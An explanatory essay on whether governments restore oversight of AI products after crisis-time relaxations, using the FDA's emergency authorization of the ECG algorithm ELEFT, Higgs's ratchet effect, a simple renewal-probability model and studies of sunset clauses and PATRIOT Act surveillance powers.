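# Whether Emergency Relaxations of AI Oversight Are Undone After a Crisis

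## What an emergency relaxation is and what it means to undo one

In an emergency relaxation, a government cites a crisis to temporarily reduce the checks a product or system must pass before or during use. Since 2020, some have allowed artificial intelligence (AI) into hospitals. ELEFT, for example, is a machine-learning program that reads ten seconds of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and predicts whether the main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat, a possible sign of heart failure. From May 11, 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed its use on adults with known or suspected COVID-19 without the ordinary review. FDA (2023) reissued the permission when ELEFT passed from Eko Devices to Anumana, and the agency's public list, *Other Medical Device EUAs*, still included it in November 2023. The cardiology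 magazine DAIC (2023) reported that Anumana had by then obtained ordinary clearance for a related algorithm.

Oversight of a product like this consists of checks before use, monitoring during use, and the power to withdraw it. For ELEFT, the FDA relaxed the checks but kept much of the rest. Anumana must report adverse events, and hospitals must keep records of use. The company may not change the program without the FDA's agreement, and the FDA can revoke its permission. Anumana's advertising may not suggest that ELEFT is safe or effective for its authorized purpose.

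### Four legal forms

Governments can relax a check in four ways, and the choice affects what somebody must later do to bring the check back.

Under enforcement discretion, a regulator announces that it will not, for now, act against certain breaches of a rule that stays in force. During the pandemic, for example, the FDA let makers of image-analysis software add features that help radiologists spot signs of COVID-19 on lung scans, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA relaxes rules on imaging modifications for COVID-19*. *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), a Federal Register notice from the FDA and its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), says that such policies are nonbinding and leave the duty to comply in place. On that reading, a company that skipped a required step was in breach throughout, and the regulator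 only has to withdraw its announcement to restore normal enforcement.

An emergency authorization makes a product lawful on special terms. In the United States, the FDA issues emergency use authorizations (EUAs), which permit unapproved medical products, or unapproved uses of approved ones, during a declared emergency. ELEFT has an EUA.

A waiver lifts a particular requirement and leaves the others in force. Under the EUA statute, the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the health secretary may waive good manufacturing practice rules for a product with an EUA, so one relaxation can include another. EU lawyers more often speak of a derogation, a legal permission to depart from a rule in stated circumstances.

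Suspension is the most far-reaching form of relaxation, because a legislature, or a government with emergency powers, switches the rule off for everyone. For example, a parliament might vote that police forces need not assess the privacy effects of new cameras for the next six months. Forces that skip the assessment during that time are not in breach, and if the vote sets an end date, the duty returns without further action.

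The forms also leave different records. ELEFT's authorization has a named holder and a dated letter, so anyone can later ask what became of the product. A regulator that declines to enforce a rule may never learn who relied on that unless it asks. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, the agency published lists in October 2022 of laboratories that had notified it of their own mpox tests, and said it had not reviewed the laboratories' evidence for those tests.

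### Normal device review and what an EUA asks for instead

What an EUA replaces depends on the device. The FDA must sort medical devices into three classes by how much regulation is needed for reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Class I devices need only general controls, such as rules on manufacturing. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device. Class III devices sustain life, matter greatly to health or present a potential unreasonable risk of injury, and the FDA lacks the information to rely on general or special controls for them.

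The usual route for a moderate-risk device is 510(k) clearance. Before selling the device, the manufacturer sends the FDA information to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, so this route works only where a suitable earlier device exists. For a low- or moderate-risk device of a new type, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request. The FDA then reviews the device without comparing it to an earlier one, sets special controls for the type and creates a new category. Later manufacturers can use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with that first device. A rapid Ebola test took the De Novo route in 2019. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review, which requires evidence that the particular device is safe and effective. Software like ELEFT belongs in the middle of this scheme. FDA (2025) reviewed Anumana's later ECG algorithm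 as a class II device under 510(k).

The standard for an EUA is lower. The health secretary must first issue an EUA declaration, which states that circumstances justify emergency use. The FDA must then conclude that the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, and that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing it. The known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The FDA acknowledged, in guidance that Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) quote, that "may be effective" requires less evidence than the normal effectiveness standard.

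A product authorized on less evidence than usual may still have been tested. For ELEFT, the FDA had results from retrospective and prospective tests. Both used health records that paired ECGs with heart ultrasound, the more accurate measurement. Even so, FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2023) states that the program had not undergone the same type of review as a cleared or approved device.

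### Three kinds of return

Undoing a relaxation can mean any of three things. The first is the return of the rule, where the normal legal requirement applies again to new products. The second is review of what was deployed, where regulators put products admitted under the relaxation through the normal check or withdraw them. The third is return in practice, where organisations stop using systems that fail the normal check or never go through it.

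Suppose a country requires software that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate to pass a government test. During an epidemic, the health ministry drops the test, and forty hospitals install one company's program. Two years later the ministry reinstates the test, but only for new sales, so nobody tests the forty installed copies. The emergency rules have officially ended, but nurses in those hospitals still start each shift with a list of at-risk patients from an untested program.

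The ministry might also test the program, fail it and write to the forty hospitals, only for a dozen of them never to act on the letter. That would be a review without a full return in practice. Or hospitals might drop the program mid-epidemic because it raises too many false alarms, while the test is still suspended. If the program is tested late and passes, there is no problem with hospitals continuing to use it.

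The FDA's plan for winding down pandemic EUAs allows the gap described in the invented case. According to the legal blog site LexBlog, if a manufacturer does not intend to keep selling a reusable device, the FDA does not intend to object to hospitals using the ones they already have, provided that the device is either restored to a cleared or approved version or has updated labelling. The labelling option allows continued use without a review. Clinicians who had read ELEFT's fact sheet might have expected a stricter rule, because the FDA wrote in it that the product could no longer be used once the authorization ended.

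### Five questions to ask of a relaxation

Which of these returns follows depends a good deal on how officials set up the relaxation. It matters what ends the relaxation, who may renew it, what happens to products already in use, what evidence someone must gather in the meantime, and who checks. The EUA statute covers all five, though some of its provisions are weak.

An EUA lasts until the health secretary terminates the declaration beneath it or the FDA revokes the EUA itself, and the statute sets no date for either. The separate public health emergency declaration works the other way. It lapses after 90 days unless the secretary extends it, according to FDA's *FAQs*. Successive secretaries therefore had to act every three months to keep the COVID-19 public health emergency alive, until it lapsed in May 2023, while the EUA declarations ran on without anyone lifting a finger. (Those for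 devices now have an end date, December 26, 2026, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*.)

Nobody needs to renew an EUA declaration, so the burden falls on those who want the relaxation to stop. Under a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless someone acts to extend it, the burden would fall on those who want it to continue. The statute does mildly encourage a move to ordinary approval by requiring the secretary, once an EUA has run for more than a year, to explain to the product's sponsor in writing what stands in the way of that approval and what each of them should do about it. But the U.S. Code also commits EUA decisions to agency discretion, which leaves courts little room to second-guess them.

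The secretary must give enough advance notice that the declaration will end for manufacturers of products already in use to take back unapproved stock if they choose. Patients already receiving a product may continue with it if their doctor finds this necessary. These rules suit drugs and equipment better than software. A company can shut off software it runs over the internet, but hospitals can also install ELEFT on their own servers, and it is unclear what returning a file to the manufacturer would achieve. If the FDA has accepted a manufacturer's application for ordinary review before the declaration ends, it does not intend to object to continued distribution of the product while it decides.

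The provisions on evidence are weaker. The secretary must, as far as practicable, set conditions for monitoring and reporting adverse events, but conditions for collecting and analysing data on whether the product works are optional. The FDA did not require a follow-up study of ELEFT. Adverse event reports are a poor substitute for such data, because a program that overlooks a weak heart causes no visible incident at that moment. In January 2021, HHS nonetheless treated a low count of these reports as proof of safety when it proposed to permanently exempt 84 device types from 510(k) review. The US radiologists' association, ACR (2021), pointed out that the list included several kinds of software for reading medical images, such as programs that flag suspected cancers. HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal three months later and conceded that it had lacked adequate scientific support.

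The secretary of the department that granted an emergency use authorization (EUA) must periodically review whether it is still appropriate and how far the product has progressed towards ordinary approval. The statute does not require an independent evaluation, meaning a test by people not affiliated with the developer.

### Pandemic devices as a comparison for AI

Medical devices are an unusually good case for studying whether emergency relaxations are undone. A normal check existed before the crisis, so we can see whether it came back. The FDA must publish each authorization, termination and revocation, along with its reasons. More than six years have passed since the first pandemic EUAs, which is long enough for products to have gone through ordinary review, left the market or done neither. A few of the products were also predictive software. The FDA lists ELEFT and two other tools together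 under the heading of predictive screening.

The comparison is weaker where software changes after release. A ventilator in a storeroom remains the device the FDA authorized, but an update can turn a program into something no reviewer has seen. For ELEFT, the agency dealt with this by requiring its consent to changes. Ordinary device regulation has a related safeguard. According to the Federal Register notice, before the FDA exempts a type of device from 510(k) review, it considers whether users would readily detect a change affecting safety, by looking or by routine testing, before it caused harm. Alternatively, it considers whether such a change would leave the risk much the same. A nurse who sees a risk score on a screen is unlikely to notice that the model behind it is new. A review of deployed software would therefore have to establish which version each hospital is running, and might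 have to be repeated.

The comparison is weaker still for general-purpose systems. Each EUA must name the disease or condition the product may be used for, and ELEFT's covers a single measurement in a defined group of adults. A large language model that a hospital brings in to draft letters can also answer questions about drug doses. Testing its letters would reveal little about how well it answers those questions, and if a regulator later forbade one use, the hospital would still have the system available for the other.

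Outside medicine there may be no normal check to restore. In many places, a police force or benefits office that buys a scoring system during a crisis does not have to wait for anything like 510(k) clearance. The people being scored may not be given the kind of information EUA patients should get, which includes, where practicable, their option to refuse. If no check existed before the crisis, no rule returns when it ends, and the system is reviewed only if the organisation that bought it, a court, an auditor or a legislature decides to do so.

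## Theory: why temporary exceptions might last or end

The best-known argument that emergency measures outlive their emergencies comes from the American economic historian Robert Higgs, in the article *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985) and the book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Higgs held that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each crisis the government expanded fast, stayed large for a time and then shrank, though usually not back to its earlier size. It ended up bigger than it would have been had it kept growing at its old rate. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. According to Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Government Growth*, wartime powers tended to remain in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second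 World War.

The comparison with the old growth rate is easy to forget. A regulator might already have been planning to exempt low-risk software from review when an epidemic began. If the exemption is still in force five years later, the epidemic may have had little to do with it.

### Why a relaxation might stay

The argument that a relaxed check will stay relaxed has four premises. Ending the relaxation takes more effort than keeping it. The people who gain from it are better organised than the people who bear its risks. Money already spent under it makes people reluctant to give it up. Living with it changes what officials regard as normal.

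The premise about effort is sound for any relaxation without an end date. To repeal a law, its opponents must get a bill through every stage of the legislature, while its defenders need to stop the bill only once. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), a study of American laws with expiry dates, concludes that blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing something new. Once a government relaxes a check indefinitely, the advantage that used to protect the check protects the relaxation instead. A sunset clause puts the burden of passing a law on the relaxation's defenders, so the premise is much weaker where one exists.

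*Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2014) lists several psychological biases that add to the advantage of the status quo. People fear losses more than they value gains of the same size, overvalue what they already have, and put off changes with immediate drawbacks and delayed benefits. After two years of using software to predict which patients will deteriorate, a hospital may fight harder to keep it than it would have fought to get it, even if the software is no better than the nurses' judgement.

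A company whose program skipped review saves the cost of that review, and each extension lets it keep its customers. The patients who bear the risk are numerous, and most will never learn that the program skipped anything, so one would expect lobbying from the company but not from them. Ginsburg and colleagues describe a case, unrelated to product safety, in which temporary benefits lasted. Before Malaya became independent, a constitutional commission proposed reserving some public posts, business licences and scholarships for Malays, and suggested that these preferences expire after 15 years. The government kept them, and they were still largely intact more than half a century later.

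But a company that has paid for ordinary review has good reason to want its competitors to pay for it too. If enough companies complete the review while the relaxation is in force, the industry may lobby to restore the requirement.

Sunk costs are money or effort that nobody can recover, and logically they should not affect what people do next. They often do. Ginsburg and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who has bought ashtrays and a good ventilation system, and who therefore hesitates to ban smoking even when a ban would be more profitable. A hospital might reason in the same way about servers and staff training for a program that turned out not to work. This is a mistake, but it is easy to confuse with a legitimate worry about switching costs, which the hospital has yet to pay and should count. (Dependence on a deployed system can make those costs very high.)

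Higgs strongly emphasised changes in institutions and ideas. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he complained that fellow economists looked for the ratchet in spending statistics and missed its more important legacies. One was a generation of well-connected officials who shaped US foreign and defence policy for decades after the Second World War. Novak's *Endogenous Ratcheting* (2025) also traces the ratchet to interests and ideas.

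A regulator might similarly watch hospitals use unreviewed AI software for two years, see no disaster and conclude that the review was never needed. That conclusion could be correct, or the regulator could just have grown used to the lack of review. The regulator cannot tell which without data on how the software performed.

Even if all four premises hold, a relaxation may not survive in full. Governments reversed much of their wartime expansion, as Higgs describes. The thesis fits better with a partial return, in which the main rule comes back but some exemptions stay.

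### From bigger government to looser checks

Higgs wrote about governments gaining power, but a government that stops checking products seems to be giving some up. Read literally, his thesis may even predict that a crisis will leave AI companies with more rules to follow. Econlib gives two examples of the ratchet from this century. Federal surveillance grew after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Dodd-Frank Act tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crash.

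The usual measures of government growth would not reveal a relaxed check, because dropping an oversight review does not increase them. *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past* (1987), a review of Higgs's book, mentions two of these measures, government spending as a share of national output and the number of people the government employs.

The thesis does apply directly when the government itself uses the AI. A parliament that suspends privacy assessments for police cameras loosens a check and expands state power in the same vote. This expansion may take time to show in budgets. Econlib notes that the Social Security Act of 1935 immediately increased the power and scope of the US government but had no major effect on federal spending for another two decades.

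Bureaucratic self-interest, often a reason to expect emergency powers to persist, could also help end a relaxation of oversight for commercial products. Officials who can grant emergency authorizations gain discretion over who enters the market, which they may want to keep. But an agency that normally reviews devices also has staff, budgets and professional reputations tied to that review, so it may want to restore it.

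The difficulty of repeal, organised beneficiaries and reluctance to waste past spending protect a crisis measure in the same way whether it added a control or removed one. But Higgs's historical record is weak evidence about relaxed checks, because it consists mostly of controls that governments added.

### What an expiry date can do

Gersen is more hopeful about temporary measures. A law with an expiry date makes legislators decide twice, and they should know more the second time. Alexander Hamilton made a similar case for the US Constitution's rule that Congress may fund the army for no more than two years at a time. He expected the rule to make Congress debate the army regularly and to give the opposition a chance to warn the public each time.

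Gersen adds two reasons why the later decision may be better. First, people tend to overestimate a danger that is new, vivid and frightening, and legislators are under pressure to react at once. An expiry date lets them act without making the law permanent, and some of the fear may have passed by the time the law expires. Second, lobbyists often know more than legislators about what a law will do. A company that must ask for an extension in three years has a reason to be truthful now, because legislators can punish it later for misleading them.

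All this depends on legislators using what they learn, and Gersen gives examples on both sides. Congress extended a temporary US tax credit for hiring certain workers, and for a time made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen concludes from such cases only that neither automatic renewal nor automatic lapse is the norm. Later studies tried to settle the question by measuring renewal rates.

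The value of reconsidering a relaxation later also depends on whether there is new information to consider. Scientists learn more about a new disease whether or not a particular law requires it. But information about how well an AI system works in ordinary use exists only if someone collects it, and the FDA did not require this for ELEFT. Legislators or officials who reconsider a relaxation without such data are calmer than when they adopted it but know little more.

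People may also behave differently under a law they expect to end, which makes experience with it misleading. Gersen points out that they may rush to collect a benefit before it disappears and avoid costly changes they would make under a permanent law. In an emergency relaxation, companies might hurry unfinished products to market before it ends, and hospitals might decline to pay for training on tools they could lose within the year. The products would then look worse than they would under a permanent law.

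Expiry dates can even make relaxations more common. Gersen cites anecdotal evidence that a temporary law is harder to stop than an identical permanent one. Opponents have little reason to seek repeal in the second year of a three-year law when they could wait and block the extension. If extensions turn out to be routine, the opponents will have gained nothing by conceding at the start.

### When behaviour outlasts the law

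Even if a temporary law ends on time, people may not go back to what they did before. Ginsburg and colleagues explain this with multiple equilibria, meaning that some situations allow more than one pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing alone. If every bar in a town permits smoking, an owner who bans it may lose regulars without attracting enough new customers. But an owner may also gain nothing by permitting smoking when nearly every other bar bans it. A temporary smoking ban can move the town from the first pattern to the second, which can then last after the ban expires.

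A temporary rule may change behavior even after it ends, as a smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois, suggests. The ban took effect on January 31, 2007, and was repealed effective May 15. Every bar had allowed smoking before the ban and none did during it, but 40% stayed smoke-free after the repeal. One owner had said during the ban that his bar would bring smoking back because all bars would, but he kept it smoke-free. Others mentioned the more pleasant air or lower cleaning costs. The evidence is only suggestive, because a statewide ban was coming and some owners gave that as their reason for staying smoke-free.

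Stockholm is a counterexample. The city charged drivers to enter the centre from January to July 2006, and traffic fell by 22%. When the trial ended, traffic rose close to its old level, but public opinion did not revert. Opposition had run as high as 75% when the trial began, yet in September 52% of voters approved a permanent charge, which started in August 2007. The trial may well have made people more willing to accept the charge, even though it did not change how they drove without it.

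Both cities tested restrictions, whereas an emergency relaxation is a temporary permission. The mechanisms should work in either direction, since they favour whatever people have got used to. A relaxation could lead most hospitals to rely on predictive software when almost none had before, and staff, suppliers and training would then adjust to its use.

After the repeal in Champaign, however, bar owners could legally choose either policy. When a check on AI software returns, hospitals can legally keep using unreviewed software only if the check exempts existing installations, as in the invented case of the forty hospitals. If the law requires them to stop, their habits will last only as long as enforcement is weak. How officials write the returning rule therefore matters at least as much as how attached people have become.

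### Crises that tighten the rules

A crisis can also tighten oversight. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the policy institute Chatham House in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that a serious AI failure could bring about international rules that governments currently refuse to accept. They point to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter capital requirements for banks. They also discuss WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017. After it disrupted hospitals across the UK and cost the National Health Service £92 million, the British government centralised its response to cyberattacks.

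Wilkinson and colleagues argue that whether a crisis has this effect depends on whether people see it as a shared threat, whether someone has the accepted authority to act, whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main players' interests align. Their example of failure is COVID-19. Despite its scale, governments blamed one another, competed for vaccines and created few lasting international arrangements.

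Their successful cases differ from an emergency relaxation in what caused the crisis. At Chernobyl, in the banks and in the hospitals that WannaCry hit, the systems that people relied on had failed, so stricter checks were an obvious remedy. In the pandemic, the danger came from a virus, and ordinary device review delayed equipment that hospitals wanted at once. Whether a crisis tightens or loosens a check probably depends a good deal on whether people see the check as protection they lacked or as an obstacle.

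That view can change partway through a crisis. Suppose software allowed into use during an epidemic shuts down in dozens of intensive care units on the same night. Legislators might then impose stricter checks than the ones they had relaxed. Missed diagnoses scattered across many hospitals are much less visible and unlikely to create the pressure that Wilkinson and colleagues describe.

They also warn that the opportunity for reform closes as attention moves on. This is in tension with Gersen's hope that fear will fade before the expiry date. Fading attention does help a relaxation lapse, since a lapse requires nobody to do anything. But reviewing the products that entered use during the relaxation requires money, staff and somebody in charge, which are harder to obtain once the public has lost interest. The rule could therefore come back on schedule while those products go unexamined.

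### A model of repeated renewal

A simple model shows how much an expiry date determines whether a relaxation ends. Suppose the relaxation has expiry dates at regular intervals. At each one, it lapses with probability r, the legislature makes it permanent with probability q, and otherwise the legislature renews it for one more period. The probabilities are the same at every expiry date, and r and q are not both zero.

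Suppose that at each expiry date a temporary relaxation lapses with probability r, becomes permanent with probability q, or is renewed by the legislature with probability 1 − r − q. Let L be the chance that it ever lapses. Renewal leaves this chance unchanged, so L = r + (1 − r − q)L, which gives L = r/(r + q).

The expected number of periods until the relaxation either lapses or becomes permanent, T, follows in the same way. The relaxation runs for one period, and with probability 1 − r − q it is then still temporary, with T more periods expected. So T = 1 + (1 − r − q)T, which gives T = 1/(r + q).

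| r (lapse) | q (made permanent) | Chance that it ever lapses | Expected periods until either outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 2.5 |

If r and q are both 0.1, the relaxation is as likely to become permanent as to lapse, and one or the other happens after five periods on average. If the legislature never makes it permanent and r is 0.1, it is certain to lapse eventually, but only after ten periods on average. The chance that it survives ten expiry dates is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Roughly one in eight such measures would survive twenty, which is forty years if each period lasts two years.

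The same sunset clause is compatible with all four rows of the table. The clause fixes the length of a period, while r and q depend on politics, evidence and voting rules. If r and q stay the same, halving the period halves the expected time in years but does not change the chance of an eventual lapse. Gersen similarly concludes that whether a law is formally temporary or permanent need not indicate how long it will last.

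Voting rules can change the probabilities. *Extempore* (Ayres, 2014), a reply to Ginsburg and colleagues, describes a trial at Yale Law School that moved autumn exams from January to December. Ayres argued that the school should offset the pull of the status quo by keeping the new dates only if two-thirds of the faculty voted for them. A legislature could require the same majority to extend a relaxation. If that raised r from 0.1 to 0.2 and cut q from 0.1 to 0.05, the chance of an eventual lapse would rise from 50% to 80%. But a minority could also end a relaxation that was still saving lives.

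The model covers only whether the rule returns, not what happens to products already in use when the relaxation lapses. It leaves out early repeal, although Congress repealed the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 after three of its intended five years. It also leaves out renewals that narrow the relaxation, perhaps by excluding the riskiest products.

Its assumption of constant probabilities is more serious. The chance of a lapse may rise as the emergency recedes, or fall as hospitals and companies come to depend on the relaxation. Suppose that q is zero, so no legislature ever votes to make the relaxation permanent, and that r starts at 0.1. If r stays constant, the relaxation is certain to lapse eventually, but if growing dependence halves r at every expiry date, the chance that it ever lapses is only about 19%.

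A new crisis can change legislators' decision about renewal at any point. If a second wave of infection arrives a month before an exception expires, they become much more likely to renew it, whatever they have learned since the first wave. Even a lapse may not be final, because a government that has relaxed a check once already has the legal text, the list of suppliers and the precedent it needs to do so again.

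## Studies of sunset clauses: how often temporary laws end

The model of repeated renewal did not estimate how likely a measure is to lapse at each expiry date or how likely a legislature is to make it permanent. Only some researchers who have studied sunset clauses counted lapses or renewals. Others asked whether a clause helps a bill pass, or whether anyone examines a law properly before renewing it. The evidence from all these studies comes mostly from security laws, taxes and government boards, so it bears only indirectly on relaxed checks for products.

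### Expiry in Israel and renewal in US states

Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* describes a study that used several methods to trace the use of temporary laws by the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, although legal scholars have often assumed that such laws hardly ever end. Temporary laws made up 3.49% of the laws passed by the first Knesset, elected in 1949, and 15.41% of those passed by the nineteenth, which sat until 2015.

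A high expiry rate over such a long period is less reassuring than it seems. A law that parliament renewed nine times before letting it lapse still counts as expired, and a law from the 1950s has had some sixty years to expire. Parliament may also let a temporary law lapse because it has moved the same rules into a permanent one.

One Israeli case resembles an emergency relaxation quite closely. Security guards used to leave their guns with their employer after a shift, until a temporary provision let them take the weapons home. Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, reports that the public security minister, acting alone, could extend this provision, and that ministers had done so repeatedly for five years. Campaigners complained that nobody had collected data on its effects. In the summer of 2020 the minister justified another extension by citing Israel's planned annexation of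 the Jordan Valley. The government then dropped the annexation, but the guards still had their guns at home that autumn, when the provision came up for extension again.

Many US state legislatures set expiry dates for the boards that regulate professions such as physiotherapy or massage. Legislative staff or auditors usually review a board before it expires, and the board closes unless the legislature renews it. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results of 505 reviews of boards and laws in 11 states, most of them from 2005 to 2014. They measured renewal at a single decision, and most of the endings were in Ohio.

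| States | Reviews | Ended | Renewed | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 505 | 104 | 401 | 21% |
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 195 | 29% |
| The other 10 | 231 | 25 | 206 | 11% |

Ohio reviews far more small boards and ad hoc committees than the other states, and few people are likely to fight for a committee that has stopped meeting. A relaxation that hospitals and software companies use every day is probably more like the boards in the other ten states, four of which ended nothing.

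The American and Israeli figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because Baugus and Bose counted single decisions, while Bar-Siman-Tov looked at what eventually happened to each law. If each board has an 11% chance of ending at every review, about half would be gone after six reviews (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50). But states typically hold these reviews four to twelve years apart, so six reviews would take 24 to 72 years.

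Security laws seem to last longer. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), a report for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, cites an international study by John Finn, who concluded that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire. Canada provides an exception. In February 2007 its House of Commons refused to extend two powers from 2001, which covered preventive arrest and compulsory questioning, but Parliament brought both back in 2013.

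### Why these rates do not show what the clause did

Legislators choose which laws get a sunset clause, and their reasons vary. Some laws meet a temporary need, such as housing people after an earthquake. Others are so controversial that their sponsors offer an expiry date to win votes. In a third group, the date serves largely to lower the law's projected cost. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (2022), Underhill and Ayres give the example of the 2017 US tax cuts, which were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years with their expiry dates and $2.2 trillion without them. Critics said at the time that Congress would probably extend the cuts, and in July 2025 it made most of the cuts for individuals permanent.

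This makes raw lapse rates misleading in both directions. Suppose there are 100 temporary relaxations. Sixty cover needs that disappear within two years, such as permission to use a particular stock of ventilators, and nobody asks for an extension. The legislature lets ten of the other forty lapse and renews thirty. The lapse rate is 70%, but the clause ended something that would otherwise have continued in only ten cases.

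In a second hypothetical case, companies lobby for all 100 relaxations. The legislature renews 80 at the expiry date and lets 20 lapse. Without an expiry date, it would have repealed only two over the same period. The sunset clauses therefore ended 18 relaxations that would otherwise have stayed, nearly twice as many as in the first case, although the lapse rate is far lower.

None of these researchers ran a fair test, which would compare how long similar laws lasted with and without a sunset clause. The closest is a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, discussed by Baugus and Bose, that compared state budgets. Waller found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, since thrifty states may be more (or less) likely to adopt sunset laws.

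### Does a sunset clause make a law easier to pass?

An expiry date may also affect whether a legislature adopts a relaxation at all. If it wins over legislators who would have voted against a permanent version, some relaxations will exist only because they were supposed to be temporary.

*Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) compared how often bills with and without sunset provisions passed in the 110th US Congress (2007 to 2009). According to Underhill and Ayres, the study used a random sample of 1,025 bills, about 31% of which had some time limit. Congress passed 13% of the bills with sunset provisions and 5% of the permanent ones. The study did not measure expiry, renewal or the quality of any review.

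That gap has its own selection problem. Sponsors may add sunset clauses to bills that are already in trouble, which would make the clauses look less useful than they are. Minor or routine bills may also be more likely to have them, which would have the opposite effect. To get around this, *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* uses the number of children each legislator has. It assumes that this number is related to how readily legislators use sunset clauses but has no other connection to whether their bills pass. If so, any difference in passage associated with the number of children must come from the clauses. Using this method, Fagan and Bilgel estimated that a clause raises the probability of passage by about 60%, or by about 20% for bills that already have one.

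I would be surprised if the assumption held exactly.

Legislators with large families may also differ from others in age, seniority or party, which could affect how their bills fare. The 60% is best treated as a rough indication that expiry dates help.

Underhill and Ayres looked for the same effect in individual opinions. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 US adults through an online marketplace for small tasks and showed each of them a randomly chosen version of a proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The law was liberal, neutral or conservative. It had either no sunset clause, a standard clause that would end it after five years unless Congress renewed it, or a conditional clause that would end it after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

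Across all the laws, neither kind of clause significantly changed support. Both kinds raised support for the conservative laws, mainly because liberals became more willing to accept them, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect. They warn that the experiment was too small to be fully reliable about subgroups, and their participants were members of the public, who may react differently from legislators. People who read about a law with either clause were also less likely to think that Congress would keep it if it proved ineffective. Some of that confidence may be misplaced, since legislatures often renew temporary laws.

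Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), an Israeli team, found in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* that responses to a temporary option depend on how it is presented. They asked people whether the security service should be allowed to use physical means when interrogating terrorism suspects. Among respondents who saw only one version of a new policy, approval did not differ significantly between the temporary version (60.2%) and the permanent one (55.0%). In another experiment, respondents could choose either version or reject the policy, and 43.8% approved it for a limited time, 17.5% approved it permanently and 38.7% rejected it. No comparison group had to choose between permanence and rejection alone, so it is unclear how many of the 43.8% would otherwise have rejected the policy. But when the team asked people who had just rejected an open-ended policy whether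 they would accept it for six months, about 11% agreed.

The team also told some respondents that the policy was already in force and asked whether to extend it.

| Time the policy had been in force | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| None (new policy) | 59.2% |
| 6 months | 72.8% |
| 1 year | 73.5% |
| 2 years | 77.4% |
| 5 years | 75.8% |

Being in force for six months raised respondents' support for a policy nearly as much as being in force for five years. Respondents had no information about whether the policy had worked, although Motsenok and colleagues suggest that some may have taken the proposal to extend it as a sign that it had.

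Together, these effects could make a sunset clause increase the expected time under a relaxation. Suppose a relaxation without a clause has probability p of passing and, if passed, lasts D years on average. With a clause, it passes with probability p′ and lasts T years on average, including renewals. The expected time under the relaxation is pD without the clause and p′T with it, so the clause reduces that time only if T/D is smaller than p/p′. If a clause makes passage 60% more likely, p/p′ is 1/1.6, or 0.625. A relaxation that would last eight years without a clause would then have to last less than five years with one for the clause to reduce the expected time.

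The case for a sunset clause looks stronger in an acute crisis. When legislators are frightened enough to pass almost anything, an expiry date can hardly raise the chance that a relaxation passes, so it can only shorten the relaxation. The danger that the clause will help a relaxation pass is greater for proposals that legislators would normally reject, especially those whose sponsors wanted them before the crisis. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, argue that nobody should make a law temporary merely to overcome opposition to it. This may be too strict for emergencies, since a relaxation that passes more easily can also save lives.

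### American surveillance powers since 2001

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, expanded the government's surveillance powers. Sixteen of its sections were set to expire on December 31, 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. It kept expiry dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and court orders for business records. A third temporary power, enacted in 2004, allowed surveillance of foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

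Congress renewed these three powers several times, and Molloy and colleagues describe the evaluation behind the renewals as very limited. The powers lapsed on June 1, 2015. Congress restored them a day later in the USA FREEDOM Act, which also stopped the National Security Agency from using the business records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The expiry date gave reformers a chance to change the law, but they depended on classified documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked two years earlier, because no official review had told the public about the bulk collection.

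All three powers lapsed again on March 15, 2020, after Congress failed to agree on an extension, though the government could still use them in investigations that had begun before that date. Congress had made fourteen of the original sixteen sections from 2001 permanent within five years, and the other two had lasted more than eighteen years.

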